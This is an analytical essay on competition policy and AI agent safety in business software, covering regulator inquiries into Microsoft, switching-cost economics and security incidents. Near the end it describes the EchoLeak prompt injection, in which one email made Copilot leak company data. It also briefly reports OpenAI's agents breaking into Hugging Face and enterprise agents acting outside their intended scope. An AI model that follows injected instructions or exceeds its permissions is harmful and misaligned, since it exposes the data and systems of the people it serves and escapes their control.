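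The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, opposed the investigation from the start. ITIF's *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) welcomed the regulator's decision not to open a similar case on cloud services, but doubted that business software met the conditions for intervention. This objection has some force because AI products are changing fast. If companies soon do most of their work through agents instead of office applications, owning a suite may give a company less power. Microsoft might equally use its suite to win the agent market before that happens, which is why the CMA has to look five years ahead.

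Most of the other responses supported the CMA. Adshead (2026), in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*, counted 25 organisations in favour in June. That count is weak evidence of the designation's merits, since companies that compete with Microsoft have more reason to respond than satisfied customers do. Google, for example, supported the designation and cited the European server and Teams remedies as precedents for acting quickly. Google put Gemini into its own office suite in 2025, but a designation of Microsoft would not apply to that bundle.

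The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027 (*Proposed decision*, 2026). A designation wouldn't change prices or contracts by itself, because the CMA would have to consult on each conduct requirement first. It could also accept voluntary changes from Microsoft if they would help customers sooner.

In July the regulator also opened a separate consumer protection case about Microsoft's household subscriptions. It is examining whether Microsoft clearly told Personal and Family subscribers about their options before renewal when it changed their plans and added features such as Copilot. The regulator has made no finding. Business buyers have procurement staff to read the terms, but a small company may renew its software much as a household does.

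### The US inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a broad inquiry into Microsoft in late 2024, covering cloud computing, software licensing, security products and AI. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency had sent Microsoft's competitors formal demands for information, including on how Microsoft bundles AI, security and identity software with other products. At that point the FTC hadn't brought a case.

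Microsoft's dealings with the US government show why security bundles might concern the agency. ProPublica reported in November 2024 that after a series of cyberattacks, Microsoft had given federal agencies free upgrades to its premium security products and consultants to install them. When the free period ended, replacing the products would have been expensive and disruptive, so agencies started to pay. Microsoft said it was responding to an urgent request from the government. The upgrades probably made the agencies safer, but they also took customers from rival security companies without a contest over whose products worked best.

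### Safety as a quality that competition should improve

US courts have accepted since at least 1978 that competition should make products safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, decided that year, an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that customers' freedom to choose improves every part of a bargain, including "quality, service, safety, and durability".

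The argument assumes that customers can recognise safety. If they can't, price competition may well reward the careless engineer, as in Akerlof's market for used cars. The Court didn't deny that this could happen, but it left exceptions to Congress. For agents, the same reasoning suggests that unbundling would help most with the kinds of safety that buyers can test, such as reliability and permissions, and would do little to reduce misalignment, even if every agent were sold separately at a fair price.

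Judge Jackson came closest to treating poor security as a harm caused by a bundle. In his 1999 findings of fact in the Internet Explorer case, he found that binding the browser to Windows had "jeopardized the stability and security of the operating system". A browser crash was more likely to crash the whole computer, and a virus that got in through the browser could more easily spread to the rest of the system. People who never used the browser bore this risk too. An AI assistant with access to a company's email, files and sales records creates a similar danger. The Microsoft appeal, however, focused on how the company had excluded its rivals, and the settlement set no security standard.

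The European Commission also protected competition in security products. When the chipmaker Intel bought the security company McAfee in 2011, the Commission worried that Intel would design its chips to work better with McAfee's software than with competitors' software. It approved the deal after Intel promised to give rival security companies the information they needed and not to hinder their products. The Commission wanted customers to keep a choice of security software, and didn't try to decide which product was safest.

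The CMA also wants to open up business software because it believes the country is more resilient when organisations can switch and combine services, especially AI, and so depend less on a single provider. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, made a similar point after the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024, when she said that concentration can create fragile systems. A regulator may be better placed to pursue this resilience than individual buyers, who have little reason to pay for variety. The benefit is in limiting the damage from a failure rather than in making agents fail less often.

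In the Media Player and Teams cases, the European Commission mainly looked at market power, distribution and technical access. It didn't need to establish whether the excluded product was safer, so it left no method for comparing safety. A regulator that wanted to know whether Copilot's bundle was keeping out safer agents would have to commission its own tests or rely on the same patchy disclosures as buyers.

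### When closing a system protects security

A vendor asked to open its software suite to rivals can argue that doing so would make customers less safe. IBM made a similar argument in the 1930s, when it required companies that leased its tabulating machines to use only IBM punch cards, on the grounds that inferior cards would make the machines malfunction. The Supreme Court ruled against IBM in 1936 because IBM could have specified the requirements for cards and let other companies make cards that met them. A suite vendor worried about careless outside agents could likewise publish security requirements and admit any agent that met them.

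The settlement of the Internet Explorer case required Microsoft to disclose how other companies' software could work with Windows, but not details that would compromise systems such as encryption, authentication or virus protection. The EU's Digital Markets Act now similarly requires Apple and other large platform companies to let rivals' products work with their operating systems, but allows strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of those systems.

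Courts have been more generous to Apple in the United States. When Epic Games challenged Apple's control over how people install apps on iPhones, the Ninth Circuit accepted in 2023 that security and privacy could justify the restrictions. Apple's closed system gave customers a distinct alternative to Google's more open one, so the restrictions arguably increased competition between phones even though they reduced it between app stores. This argument is weaker for office suites. A person can consider security when buying their next phone, but a company that has used one suite for fifteen years won't usually replace it to get a different policy on outside agents.

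The CrowdStrike outage also became part of this dispute. CrowdStrike's software ran in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. A Microsoft spokesperson told The Wall Street Journal that the company couldn't close off Windows as Apple had done with its own system, because of a 2009 agreement with the European Commission. Microsoft had promised in that agreement to give other security companies the same access to Windows that its own security products had.

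The promise was narrower than Microsoft's explanation suggested. It required equal access, so Microsoft could have moved all security software, including its own, out of the kernel. The Commission replied that Microsoft had never raised the matter with it and was free to change its security arrangements within competition law. Since the outage, Microsoft has been working with security companies to let their products run outside the kernel. Equal treatment was a useful test because a vendor that really considers a kind of access too dangerous should be willing to give it up too.

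Salesforce's limits on access to Slack data are a harder case, and they apply directly to AI. Salesforce bought Slack in 2021, a year after Slack complained about Teams. In May 2025 it changed its terms so that other companies' software may no longer copy Slack messages in bulk, keep them for long, or use them to train language models. Companies such as Glean, which sells an AI assistant that searches all of a customer's workplace software, used to keep their own index of a customer's messages. They now have to send Slack a query for each search.

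Salesforce also set a much lower limit for new installations of commercial apps that it hasn't approved for Slack's marketplace. These apps can request 15 messages a minute from a conversation's history, or 21,600 a day, so one couldn't keep up with a company whose staff write 50,000 messages a day.

Salesforce said the changes would protect customers' data, and there is a reasonable case for that. Each copy of a company's messages gives attackers another place to steal them from, and a copy may keep messages that an employee has deleted or show messages to people who no longer have permission to read them. But the restrictions apply even if the customer has checked the other vendor's security and wants that vendor to have a copy. Salesforce also sells its own AI search and agents, so it benefits if competing products work less well.

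Salesforce could deal with much of the risk through a narrower rule, such as requiring outside companies to encrypt their copies, delete a message when Slack does, and follow the same permissions. No competition authority appears to have ruled on whether it should. EU law on abuse of dominance might not apply, since Slack is smaller than its rival Teams, and a UK designation of Microsoft wouldn't cover Salesforce. The current rule, though meant to protect a company's data, may therefore prevent the company from giving a safer outside agent the messages it needs, and leave it using one that is easier to hijack.

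## Switching costs and an incumbent's reasons to invest in safety

Even if a rival's safer agent had full access to a company's data and didn't have to compete with a bundle discount, a company already running another agent would have to spend time and money to change. Economists call this a switching cost. Switching costs help the incumbent, the vendor whose software the company already uses, keep customers who know that a safer agent is available. It is less clear whether they also make the incumbent neglect safety, because a vendor with profitable, loyal customers has more to lose from a disaster.

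### Bargains first, profits later

The economist Paul Klemperer developed the standard account of switching costs in the 1980s. In his account, vendors compete hard for customers who don't yet have a supplier, then earn their profits from customers who can't easily leave.

Suppose two vendors sell identical agents that cost $50,000 a year to supply. Each customer needs an agent for two years, and changing vendors costs the customer $30,000. In the second year, the incumbent can charge almost $80,000, because switching to a rival that charges $50,000 would cost the customer $80,000 in total. Both vendors expect this extra $30,000, so they compete for new customers until the first-year price falls to about $20,000. The customer pays $100,000 over the two years, which is what the agent costs to supply.

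In this example, lock-in changes when customers pay but not how much. Klemperer thought that switching costs in real markets usually raise prices overall, but the evidence is mixed. Brian Viard showed in 2007 that prices for large customers fell after US businesses gained the right, in 1993, to keep their toll-free numbers when changing phone companies. But a 2009 study of orange juice and margarine by Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Peter Rossi found that moderate switching costs can lower prices. Business software is more like phone contracts than groceries.

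AI assistants still seem to be at the bargain stage, when vendors keep prices low to win customers. Microsoft includes a basic version, Copilot Chat, in most of its enterprise licences at no extra cost. A competitor, identified only as an "Anonymous Provider of AI Services", told the CMA that this gets staff using Microsoft's AI before their employer has considered alternatives.

### How much worse an incumbent can be

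Once switching is costly for a customer, an incumbent can profit by charging more or by letting quality slip. Suppose a large retailer looks three years ahead, and changing the AI agent that handles its refunds would cost $1.5 million. A rival's agent would have to save the retailer more than $1.5 million over those three years, or $500,000 a year, to justify the move. At equal prices, the incumbent's agent could cause up to $500,000 a year more in expected losses than the rival's, and the retailer would still be right to keep it.

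If leaving costs S and the buyer looks T years ahead, the incumbent can cause up to S/T more in losses each year than a rival before switching saves the buyer money. When leaving costs $1.5 million, a finance chief who wants every project to pay for itself within a year would put up with $1.5 million a year in extra losses, while one who looks five years ahead would put up with only $300,000. A shorter contract doesn't reduce these limits unless it also makes leaving cheaper.

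The $500,000 limit applies to all of the incumbent's disadvantages combined. If its agent also costs $200,000 a year more than the rival's, only $300,000 is left for extra losses. A rival can lower this limit by paying for part of the move. If it offered $600,000 of free migration work, the retailer's own switching cost would fall to $900,000, and the incumbent could be worse by only $300,000 a year.

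A vendor that can raise its price should usually prefer that to cutting safety work. If cutting safety work would save the vendor $100,000 a year on this customer but cost the customer $400,000 in extra losses, the vendor would do better to keep the safety work and charge up to $400,000 more. This reasoning fails when a three-year contract fixes the price, because cutting costs is then the only way to earn more from the customer. It also fails when the customer can't see the decline in safety, because the vendor can then raise its price and cut safety work, and could exceed the $500,000 without losing the customer.

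Competition for new customers gives existing ones some protection, because a vendor usually runs the same models and filters for everyone, even if it offers newcomers a lower price. If it improves them to win a bank's business, a retailer that already uses the product benefits too. Most Microsoft 365 customers hadn't bought Copilot by the spring of 2026, so vendors still have plenty of new customers to compete for. The protection will weaken as fewer potential customers remain, and it doesn't extend to logs and monitoring, which a vendor can withhold from customers on cheaper plans.

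### What is cheap to change and what is expensive

Some parts of an agent are much easier to replace than others. The table divides the retailer's $1.5 million into invented but plausible amounts.

| Layer | What the retailer would have to do | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Adjust the agent's instructions and repeat the tests | $60,000 |
| Connectors and permissions | Link the new agent to orders, payments and email, and decide again what it may do | $540,000 |
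| Stored context | Move or recreate case histories, corrections and company knowledge | $300,000 |
| Staff and procedures | Retrain supervisors, rewrite procedures and run both agents side by side for a while | $600,000 |

On these figures, the retailer would switch models alone to save more than $20,000 a year, but would change everything only to save more than $500,000 a year. A rival to the model developer could therefore win the retailer's business by offering one twenty-fifth of the saving that a rival to the platform vendor would need to offer.

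#### Models

Changing models can be almost effortless in a product like Copilot, whose automatic mode chooses a model for each task, but companies that build their own agents tend to stay with the same developer. Menlo Ventures found in mid-2025 that only 11% of the companies it surveyed had changed model developers in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same developer. Technology chiefs interviewed that year by Andreessen Horowitz, another investment firm, said agents were making it harder to change models, because their companies had tuned long chains of instructions to one model and would have to check every step again.

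Low switching costs encourage developers to make safer models only if whoever chooses the model cares about safety. The platform vendor usually caps its liability, so it has limited reason to pay more for a model that is harder to hijack, unless its customers ask for one.

#### Connectors and stored context

Connectors are getting cheaper to replace. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it in 2025. A retailer that builds an MCP connector to its order system can use it with agents from several vendors.

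A common standard such as MCP doesn't guarantee equal access. Microsoft's Work IQ organises information about a company's people, documents and communications for AI tools to use. According to the Anonymous Provider of AI Services, other companies' agents can connect to it through MCP only if the customer has a Copilot licence. The provider says these agents can still get ordinary access to Microsoft 365 data, but that this gives them less to work with, for example when they have to reason about Teams meetings. The provider competes with Copilot and wants the CMA to end this arrangement, so its comparison needs independent testing.

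If the provider is right, a company might have to keep paying for Copilot after choosing a rival. At $30 a month per employee, that would cost a company with 500 employees $180,000 a year. Unlike the cost of moving, this expense recurs every year, so the full amount is added to the yearly advantage the rival needs. In the retailer's case, that advantage would rise from $500,000 to $680,000.

#### Identity and habits

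Permissions can be hard to move because they often depend on a company's identity software. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, which campaigns against Microsoft's licence terms, argues that identity software creates a severe barrier to switching (CFSL, 2026). Microsoft includes its identity product, Entra ID, in its main enterprise plans, so customers tend to think of it as free. CFSL adds that Entra ID works with Active Directory, Microsoft's older system for managing users, in ways that Microsoft doesn't make available to competitors.

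A company can change its agent without changing its identity software, provided the new agent works properly with that software. The retailer could keep Entra ID and give a rival's refund agent its own account there. CFSL's complaint matters most for a company that wants to leave Microsoft altogether.

Habits also protect an office suite more than they protect an agent. Many employees have used Word and Excel for their whole careers, and their clients expect files in the same formats. A refund agent works mostly in the background, and perhaps a dozen people supervise it. An assistant that every employee uses daily would be much harder to replace.

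#### Using two agents at once

A company can avoid some of these costs by multi-homing, which means using competing vendors' products side by side. The retailer could leave small refunds with the incumbent's agent and send those above $500 to a safer one. It would have to build new connectors, but it would retrain fewer people and could expand the safer agent's role later.

The European Commission doubted that multi-homing had helped Teams' rivals. It observed in its September 2025 decision, in a passage the Anonymous Provider quotes, that most customers settle on one product over time, perhaps using a rival for part of their needs. They tended to settle on Teams because they already had it and considered it free. Agents may be easier to combine than chat products, because two refund agents can work on different cases without communicating, while a message sent in Slack doesn't reach a colleague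 who uses only Teams.

### What regulators have learned about switching

The CMA is trying to find out how hard it is for customers to leave Microsoft. Its *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) describes research by Jigsaw Research into how UK customers choose business software, what alternatives they have and whether they could switch. The research is qualitative, so it can show which obstacles matter to customers and why, but not how much leaving costs a typical company.

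There are better data on switching in cloud computing. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, reports that less than 1% of customers switch cloud provider, and Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that switching is especially rare among smaller businesses. Some customers may stay because they're satisfied, but the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition wasn't working well and identified obstacles to switching, including fees for moving data out and services that don't work well together.

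In March 2026 Microsoft and Amazon agreed to reduce these obstacles for UK customers. The CMA welcomed the changes but wanted further steps to help customers switch or use several clouds, and in October it still thought the companies could do more. Microsoft's *Fact sheet* responds that the company had already removed barriers to switching worldwide and invested heavily in tools for managing several clouds together.

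Data transfer fees are probably a small part of the cost of switching agents. At 8 cents per gigabyte, close to a typical list price, a company with 20,000 gigabytes of emails and documents would pay $1,600 to move them. Removing that fee would hardly reduce a $1.5 million switching cost. The fees matter more to companies that store huge amounts of data or send data between clouds every day.

#### The EU Data Act

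The EU has gone further by giving customers legal rights. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers cloud infrastructure, platforms and most software that companies use over the internet, so it should cover most agent platforms. A vendor can require no more than two months' notice before a customer starts to switch. It then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. It must help with the move and keep the service running meanwhile.

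Until 12 January 2027, a vendor may charge a departing customer no more than the switch costs the vendor. After that date, it may not charge for any part of the switch, including moving the data out. But the Act doesn't ban penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. If the retailer pays $60,000 a year and leaves with two years remaining, the vendor might still claim much of the remaining $120,000.

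The vendor must let the customer export its data in a common, machine-readable format. The export would probably include the retailer's case records and the instructions it wrote for its agent, but a vendor can withhold its own trade secrets. Infrastructure providers must also help customers reach a comparable level of service with the new provider. Software vendors don't have that duty, although they must provide open interfaces. In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing some switching rules for older contracts that are with small vendors or cover custom-made services.

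If the Act halved the retailer's $300,000 cost of moving stored context, its total switching cost would fall to $1.35 million. The incumbent could then be worse by $450,000 a year, instead of $500,000, without losing the retailer. The retailer would still have to set up permissions, retrain its supervisors and test the new agent. The Act should help a company more if it mainly needs its records back, or if its vendor would otherwise have obstructed the move.

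### Free security upgrades for US agencies

The free upgrades that Microsoft gave US agencies show how a vendor can create switching costs by improving its customers' security. After Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies through compromised software from SolarWinds, President Biden asked technology executives in August 2021 for help with cybersecurity. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella promised government agencies $150 million in technical services.

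ProPublica reconstructed what followed partly from interviews with former Microsoft employees. The free upgrades were to G5, Microsoft's most expensive government licence. Salespeople expected few agencies to give up the products when the free period ended, and one compared the offer to a drug dealer's free samples. Some lawyers questioned whether the offer complied with federal rules on gifts and competition for contracts.

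The offer closely matches Klemperer's account. If the upgrade normally costs $20 per user per month, a free year would be worth $4.8 million to an agency with 20,000 employees. It would cost Microsoft far less, since software is cheap to copy and the agency might never have bought the upgrade. If switching to a rival's equally good products would later cost the agency $6 million, and the agency looked three years ahead, Microsoft could charge up to $2 million a year more than the rival.

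The employees' accounts don't disprove Microsoft's explanation that it was answering an urgent request, because a vendor can respond to an emergency and also gain customers from it. The upgrades were useful, too. G5 included the log that exposed the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion, and an agency that had waited for a full competition between vendors would have gone longer without such tools.

The offer therefore rewarded Microsoft for providing security, but mainly when agencies first adopted its products. Once agencies depended on them, Microsoft could fall somewhat behind specialist rivals and still keep the business. An AI agent vendor could similarly offer a year of free monitoring after a widely reported attack. A buyer could accept more safely if it first agreed on the price after the free year, kept its old product's settings and scheduled a comparison with rivals before the year ended.

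### Why a secure position might pay for safety

A vendor with loyal customers may invest more in safety because it has more to lose. In Klein and Leffler's 1981 model of repeat sales, a vendor stays honest if its future profits exceed what it would gain by secretly lowering quality. Prices therefore have to exceed costs by enough to make a good reputation worth keeping.

In the running example, the vendor of a safe agent could save $50,000 a year per customer by quietly cutting its safety work. Let m be its honest yearly profit from the customer, d the chance each year that the customer finds out and leaves, and r the interest rate. A permanent yearly profit of m is worth m/r today, so honesty pays if

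d × m/r ≥ $50,000.

With an interest rate of 10%, the vendor needs these profits to stay honest:

| Chance each year that the customer finds out and leaves | Yearly profit needed per customer |
|---|---|
| 100% | $5,000 |
| 25% | $20,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 |
| 1% | $500,000 |

The safe vendor in that example earned at most $20,000 a year, so concern for its reputation would keep it honest only if the customer had at least a 25% chance of discovering the cuts and leaving. The customer would probably be that likely to notice duplicate refunds, but probably not misalignment. If the chance of discovery were only 1%, no realistic profit from keeping the customer would be enough to deter the vendor from making the cuts.

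Switching costs raise the vendor's profit, which gives it more to protect, but they also make customers less likely to leave when they discover a problem. If lock-in doubled the profit to $40,000 but halved the vendor's chance of losing the customer, to 12.5%, the vendor's incentive to be honest would not change. If customers could never leave, the vendor would lose nothing by cheating, however profitable they were. Klein and Leffler's argument therefore supports healthy profits only if the vendor can lose them by cheating.

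A large vendor can also spread the cost of safety over more users. A safety programme that costs $60 million a year works out at $3 per user for a vendor with 20 million users and $60 for one with a million. This advantage comes from having many customers, whether or not they are free to leave. A regulator could therefore make switching easier without removing it, as long as customers still chose the large vendor.

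#### The pressure to ship early

Competition might also make agents less safe by rushing vendors. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an extreme case of this in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can move faster by skipping safety precautions. In their model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks affects who wins more than skill does. Many vendors of business agents can succeed at once, so a vendor that comes second loses much less than a team does in the model.

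Switching costs bring the agent market closer to such a race. If customers tend to keep the first agent they adopt, a vendor that waits six months to fix a weakness may lose those customers for years. Anderson gave a similar explanation for the poor security of early business software. Companies competing for a market that would later be hard to leave had good reason to release products quickly and improve security afterwards. Lock-in can thus make vendors rush at the start and then give the winners less reason to do the work they skipped. Making switching easier would reduce both problems, because a vendor would gain less from being first.

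### Why market power might reduce it

In a 1975 paper, Michael Spence examined how a monopolist chooses quality. A vendor that charges everyone the same price cares most about the customers who are close to leaving, because a small price rise could lose them. It therefore chooses the quality that suits those customers, even if others value quality much more.

Suppose a vendor sells an agent to 50 banks and 50 small retailers for $100,000 a year each. A safety improvement would be worth $50,000 a year to each bank and $5,000 to each retailer, and it would cost the vendor $10,000 per customer. In total, the improvement would be worth $2.75 million to customers and cost the vendor $1 million. But if the retailers would leave after a price rise of more than $5,000, the vendor can recover only $500,000 by charging every customer $5,000 more. It would gain even less by raising the price by the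 $50,000 that the improvement is worth to a bank, because it would lose all the retailers.

The result reverses if the banks are ready to leave and the retailers are not. The vendor would then make the improvement to keep the banks, and might do so even if it cost $40,000 per customer, more than the $27,500 it is worth on average. So in Spence's analysis, a monopoly can supply too much quality as well as too little. For agents, the vendor's reason to invest in safety depends largely on whether the customers who care most about it can leave. Banks can afford to test and run several agents, but they also have the most permissions and connections to rebuild if they switch.

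A vendor can charge banks more for a log or a monitoring service by putting it in a higher tier. Charging them more for a safer model is harder if every customer uses the same one, so Spence's problem applies most to safety built into the model.

#### Evidence from security patches

Ashish Arora, Chris Forman, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang tested how competition affects software security in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010). Several vendors' products often contain the same flaw because they share code or follow the same technical standard. The researchers found that vendors released patches for these shared flaws faster when more of their direct competitors were also affected.

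Vendors also responded faster when the flaw affected companies in other markets, where they had no fear of losing customers to those companies. One likely reason is that attackers can study any vendor's patch to find the flaw, then use it against everyone who hasn't fixed it. In another 2010 paper, Arora and Telang, with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, found that once a flaw became public, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

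These findings are encouraging for agents because many platforms run on the same few models. If researchers publish a prompt injection that works on Claude, customers can see which platform blocks it first. But the study of competition measured how fast vendors repaired known flaws, not how many they introduced. Vendors could respond to rivals by getting better at repairs and still release agents too early. The study is also a poor guide to misalignment, because vendors may have no patch to release for it.

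#### When customers prefer less safety

Competition can make safety worse when customers don't bear the harm. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel showed this in 2013 using data from more than 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Drivers usually want their cars to pass, but the pollution harms everyone else. Testing stations with more competitors nearby were more lenient, and stations in competitive areas lost more customers after failing their cars.

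Some agents can also benefit the buyer while harming other people. An employer might prefer a hiring tool that fills jobs quickly, even if it unfairly rejects applicants who never find out. If vendors compete to satisfy that employer, easier switching could help the less careful one. Lower switching costs should therefore be most effective at reducing harms that buyers suffer and notice, such as duplicate refunds and successful attacks on their own accounts.

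### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft's response to the Exchange Online intrusion shows how one vendor with many locked-in customers reacted to a serious failure. In November 2023, less than four months after disclosing the intrusion, it announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. It expanded the programme in May 2024, a month after the Cyber Safety Review Board criticised its security culture. Nadella told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, including releasing new features.

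The company put money and staff into the initiative, and by September 2024 it reported that the equivalent of 34,000 engineers were working on it full time. It had also automated the replacement of the keys that sign login tokens and moved them into specially protected hardware, which addressed the weakness behind the 2023 intrusion. These safety improvements are built in, so every customer benefits from them without paying for a higher tier.

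Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the 2024 financial year because of the company's poor security, and he received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. This penalty was small compared with his total pay, which rose by 63% to $79 million, mostly because of the company's shares.

Microsoft's record since the announcement is mixed:

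| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2023 to January 2024 | Russian hackers guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multi-factor authentication, then read senior executives' email |
| May to June 2024 | Microsoft announced Recall, which stores frequent images of a user's screen, and postponed it after researchers showed how easily an attacker could read them |
| January to June 2025 | Researchers at Aim Security found that one email could make Copilot leak a company's data without anyone clicking on it; Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw |
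| July 2025 | Hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint servers after Microsoft's first patch proved incomplete |
| July 2025 | Dirk-jan Mollema, a security researcher, found a flaw in Entra ID that could have given an attacker control of almost any customer's account system; Microsoft fixed it within days |

We can't tell from this list whether Microsoft became more or less secure, because its products attract an unusual number of attackers and researchers. Old weaknesses also take years to remove, so some failures soon after the announcement were to be expected. Microsoft quickly repaired the flaw in Entra ID, which is a good sign, but like the key stolen in 2023, that single flaw could have exposed nearly every customer.

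Recall is harder to excuse as an old problem. Microsoft announced it about two weeks after Nadella told employees to put security first, while competing to sell a new generation of AI computers. Microsoft was under pressure to release AI features early even though it had a dominant operating system. The Copilot flaw is the most relevant to agents, because it allowed prompt injection in a product that can read a company's email and files. Microsoft and the researchers said they knew of no customer it had harmed.

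The initiative supports part of the case for large, profitable vendors, since few others could assign 34,000 engineers to security. It is weaker evidence that such vendors invest in security without outside pressure. Microsoft had the same resources in 2021, when it stopped replacing its old signing keys, and it expanded the programme only after hackers had read the commerce secretary's email and a government panel had published the reasons for the breach.

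## How buyers have acted when they could see differences in safety

Microsoft expanded its security programme after a government panel criticised it. Its customers could also have applied pressure by buying less, and in surveys they say security matters a great deal to them. Those answers are weaker evidence than what customers did after several failures in 2025 and 2026, and what they did when choosing a safer product meant giving something up.

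### What buyers say and what they use

Businesses surveyed by EY (2026) ranked security first among the qualities they value in a technology supplier, and AI built into the supplier's services second. But financial companies, carmakers and other manufacturers ranked AI first. That is a little surprising, because banks should have more reason than most companies to put security first. Jitterbit, which sells automation software, puts "AI accountability" at the top of its list of purchase criteria, above speed of implementation and total cost.

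For its *Survey* (2026), Okta, which sells identity software, commissioned the research company AlphaSights to question 150 IT and security decision-makers in January. AlphaSights asked how much controls on AI agents would affect whether they renewed their most expensive applications. The controls would be a significant requirement for 17%, a strong positive influence for 59% and a moderate one for 22%. Okta adds these up and reports that 98% will weigh agent controls at renewal, but only the 17% described something that might make them leave a vendor. Okta did not publish the exact wording of the question, and none of the answers includes a price.

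People tend to overstate what they would pay when they don't have to pay it, which economists call hypothetical bias. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues compared 28 studies that measured both stated and actual payments. The typical stated amount was about 1.35 times the actual one, and in some studies the gap was far larger. Most of those studies asked individuals rather than companies, so the ratio may not apply to companies. Okta's respondents didn't name an amount, so someone who would pay nothing extra and someone who would pay $10 a month could both have chosen "strong positive influence".

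Even a sincere survey answer can have little effect on a purchase. Airline passengers care more about safety than about the fare, but most choose by fare because they assume all airlines are safe enough. A company that thinks every vendor on its shortlist is equally secure will do the same. The security managers who answer these surveys also usually don't control the budget.

A more useful survey would make respondents choose between agents that differ in both price and safety. For example, it could offer one agent at $30 per user per month with a 2% yearly chance of a serious leak, and another at $36 with a 1% chance, then vary the prices. For a company with 1,000 users, the safer agent would cost $72,000 more a year. If a leak would cost the company $5 million, the lower risk is worth $50,000 a year, so even a buyer who cares about security could reasonably choose the cheaper agent.

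In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, Lenny Zeltser (2026) describes a survey in which he and Sounil Yu asked more than 300 security professionals how their organisations secure AI. The organisations most often used general-purpose security tools and processes they already had. Features that AI and cloud providers build into their products came second, controls built in-house third, and products made specifically for AI security last. Zeltser thinks it makes sense to start with existing tools, and he may be right. But the ranking also suggests that security teams seldom buy something separate to make AI safer, which favours their existing vendors.

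### After a failure became public

#### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs gave the name EchoLeak to a flaw that let an attacker use one email to make Microsoft's Copilot leak a company's data. Copilot searches a user's emails and files for relevant material before it answers a question. Once Copilot retrieved the attacker's email, the email could make it send other material to the attacker.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, and the public learned of it on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Information Security Buzz noted that Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

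Customers learned of the Copilot vulnerability only after it had been fixed. They also couldn't conclude that a rival was safer, because the researchers attributed the vulnerability to design flaws common in assistants that retrieve company documents. A customer that switched to a similar product might have got the same weakness without the fix.

There is little sign that EchoLeak hurt Microsoft commercially, although Copilot might have had more paying users without the flaw. Microsoft's share price barely moved in the week of the disclosure, but that is weak evidence. In 2007 Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal found that a software vendor's shares fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in its product, and by more if no patch was ready. Microsoft's shares often move more than that on an ordinary day, so a fall of the usual size would not have stood out.

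#### Salesloft Drift

The theft of access tokens from Salesloft in 2025 did more damage. Many companies had connected Drift, Salesloft's chat agent for sales and marketing, to their Salesforce records, using tokens that let it in without a password. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. The thieves could then use Drift's access themselves, without having to fool the agent.

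From 8 to 18 August, the attackers copied large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The theft affected up to 700 companies (CPO Magazine, *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations*). The victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, so even expert buyers had accepted the risk or missed it.

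Customers could learn much more from this incident than from EchoLeak. Larsen and colleagues at Google published the attackers' methods and told customers which records to check, including the event monitoring logs that Salesforce sells as an extra. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the thieves had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

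Drift's immediate commercial penalty came from the platforms it connected to, not from its customers. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Google later disabled Drift's connection to Workspace. Salesloft was privately owned, so it had no share price to fall, and it published no renewal figures showing how many customers left.

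The owner of a platform can punish an unsafe agent faster than hundreds of separate buyers can, and it can benefit from doing so. Salesforce sells its own agents, and Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in its core platform. A customer could reasonably decide to use fewer outside agents and buy more from its suite vendor, without any evidence that the vendor's agents resisted attacks better.

#### Hugging Face and the everyday failures of 2026

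The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is probably the most serious publicly known agent incident of 2026. It is a poor test of the enterprise market because no customer had bought or configured those agents. Customers could learn that OpenAI had failed to contain its own agents, but not much about whether a refund agent built on GPT would exceed its permissions or whether one built on a rival's model would do better. No public sales figures isolate the incident's effect on OpenAI's business.

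Most agent failures are smaller and stay inside the company. In a survey by the research firm EMA, 65% of enterprises had seen agents act outside their intended scope (Mascellino 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). If so many companies have had trouble with agents and still use them, most must be responding in some way other than giving them up.

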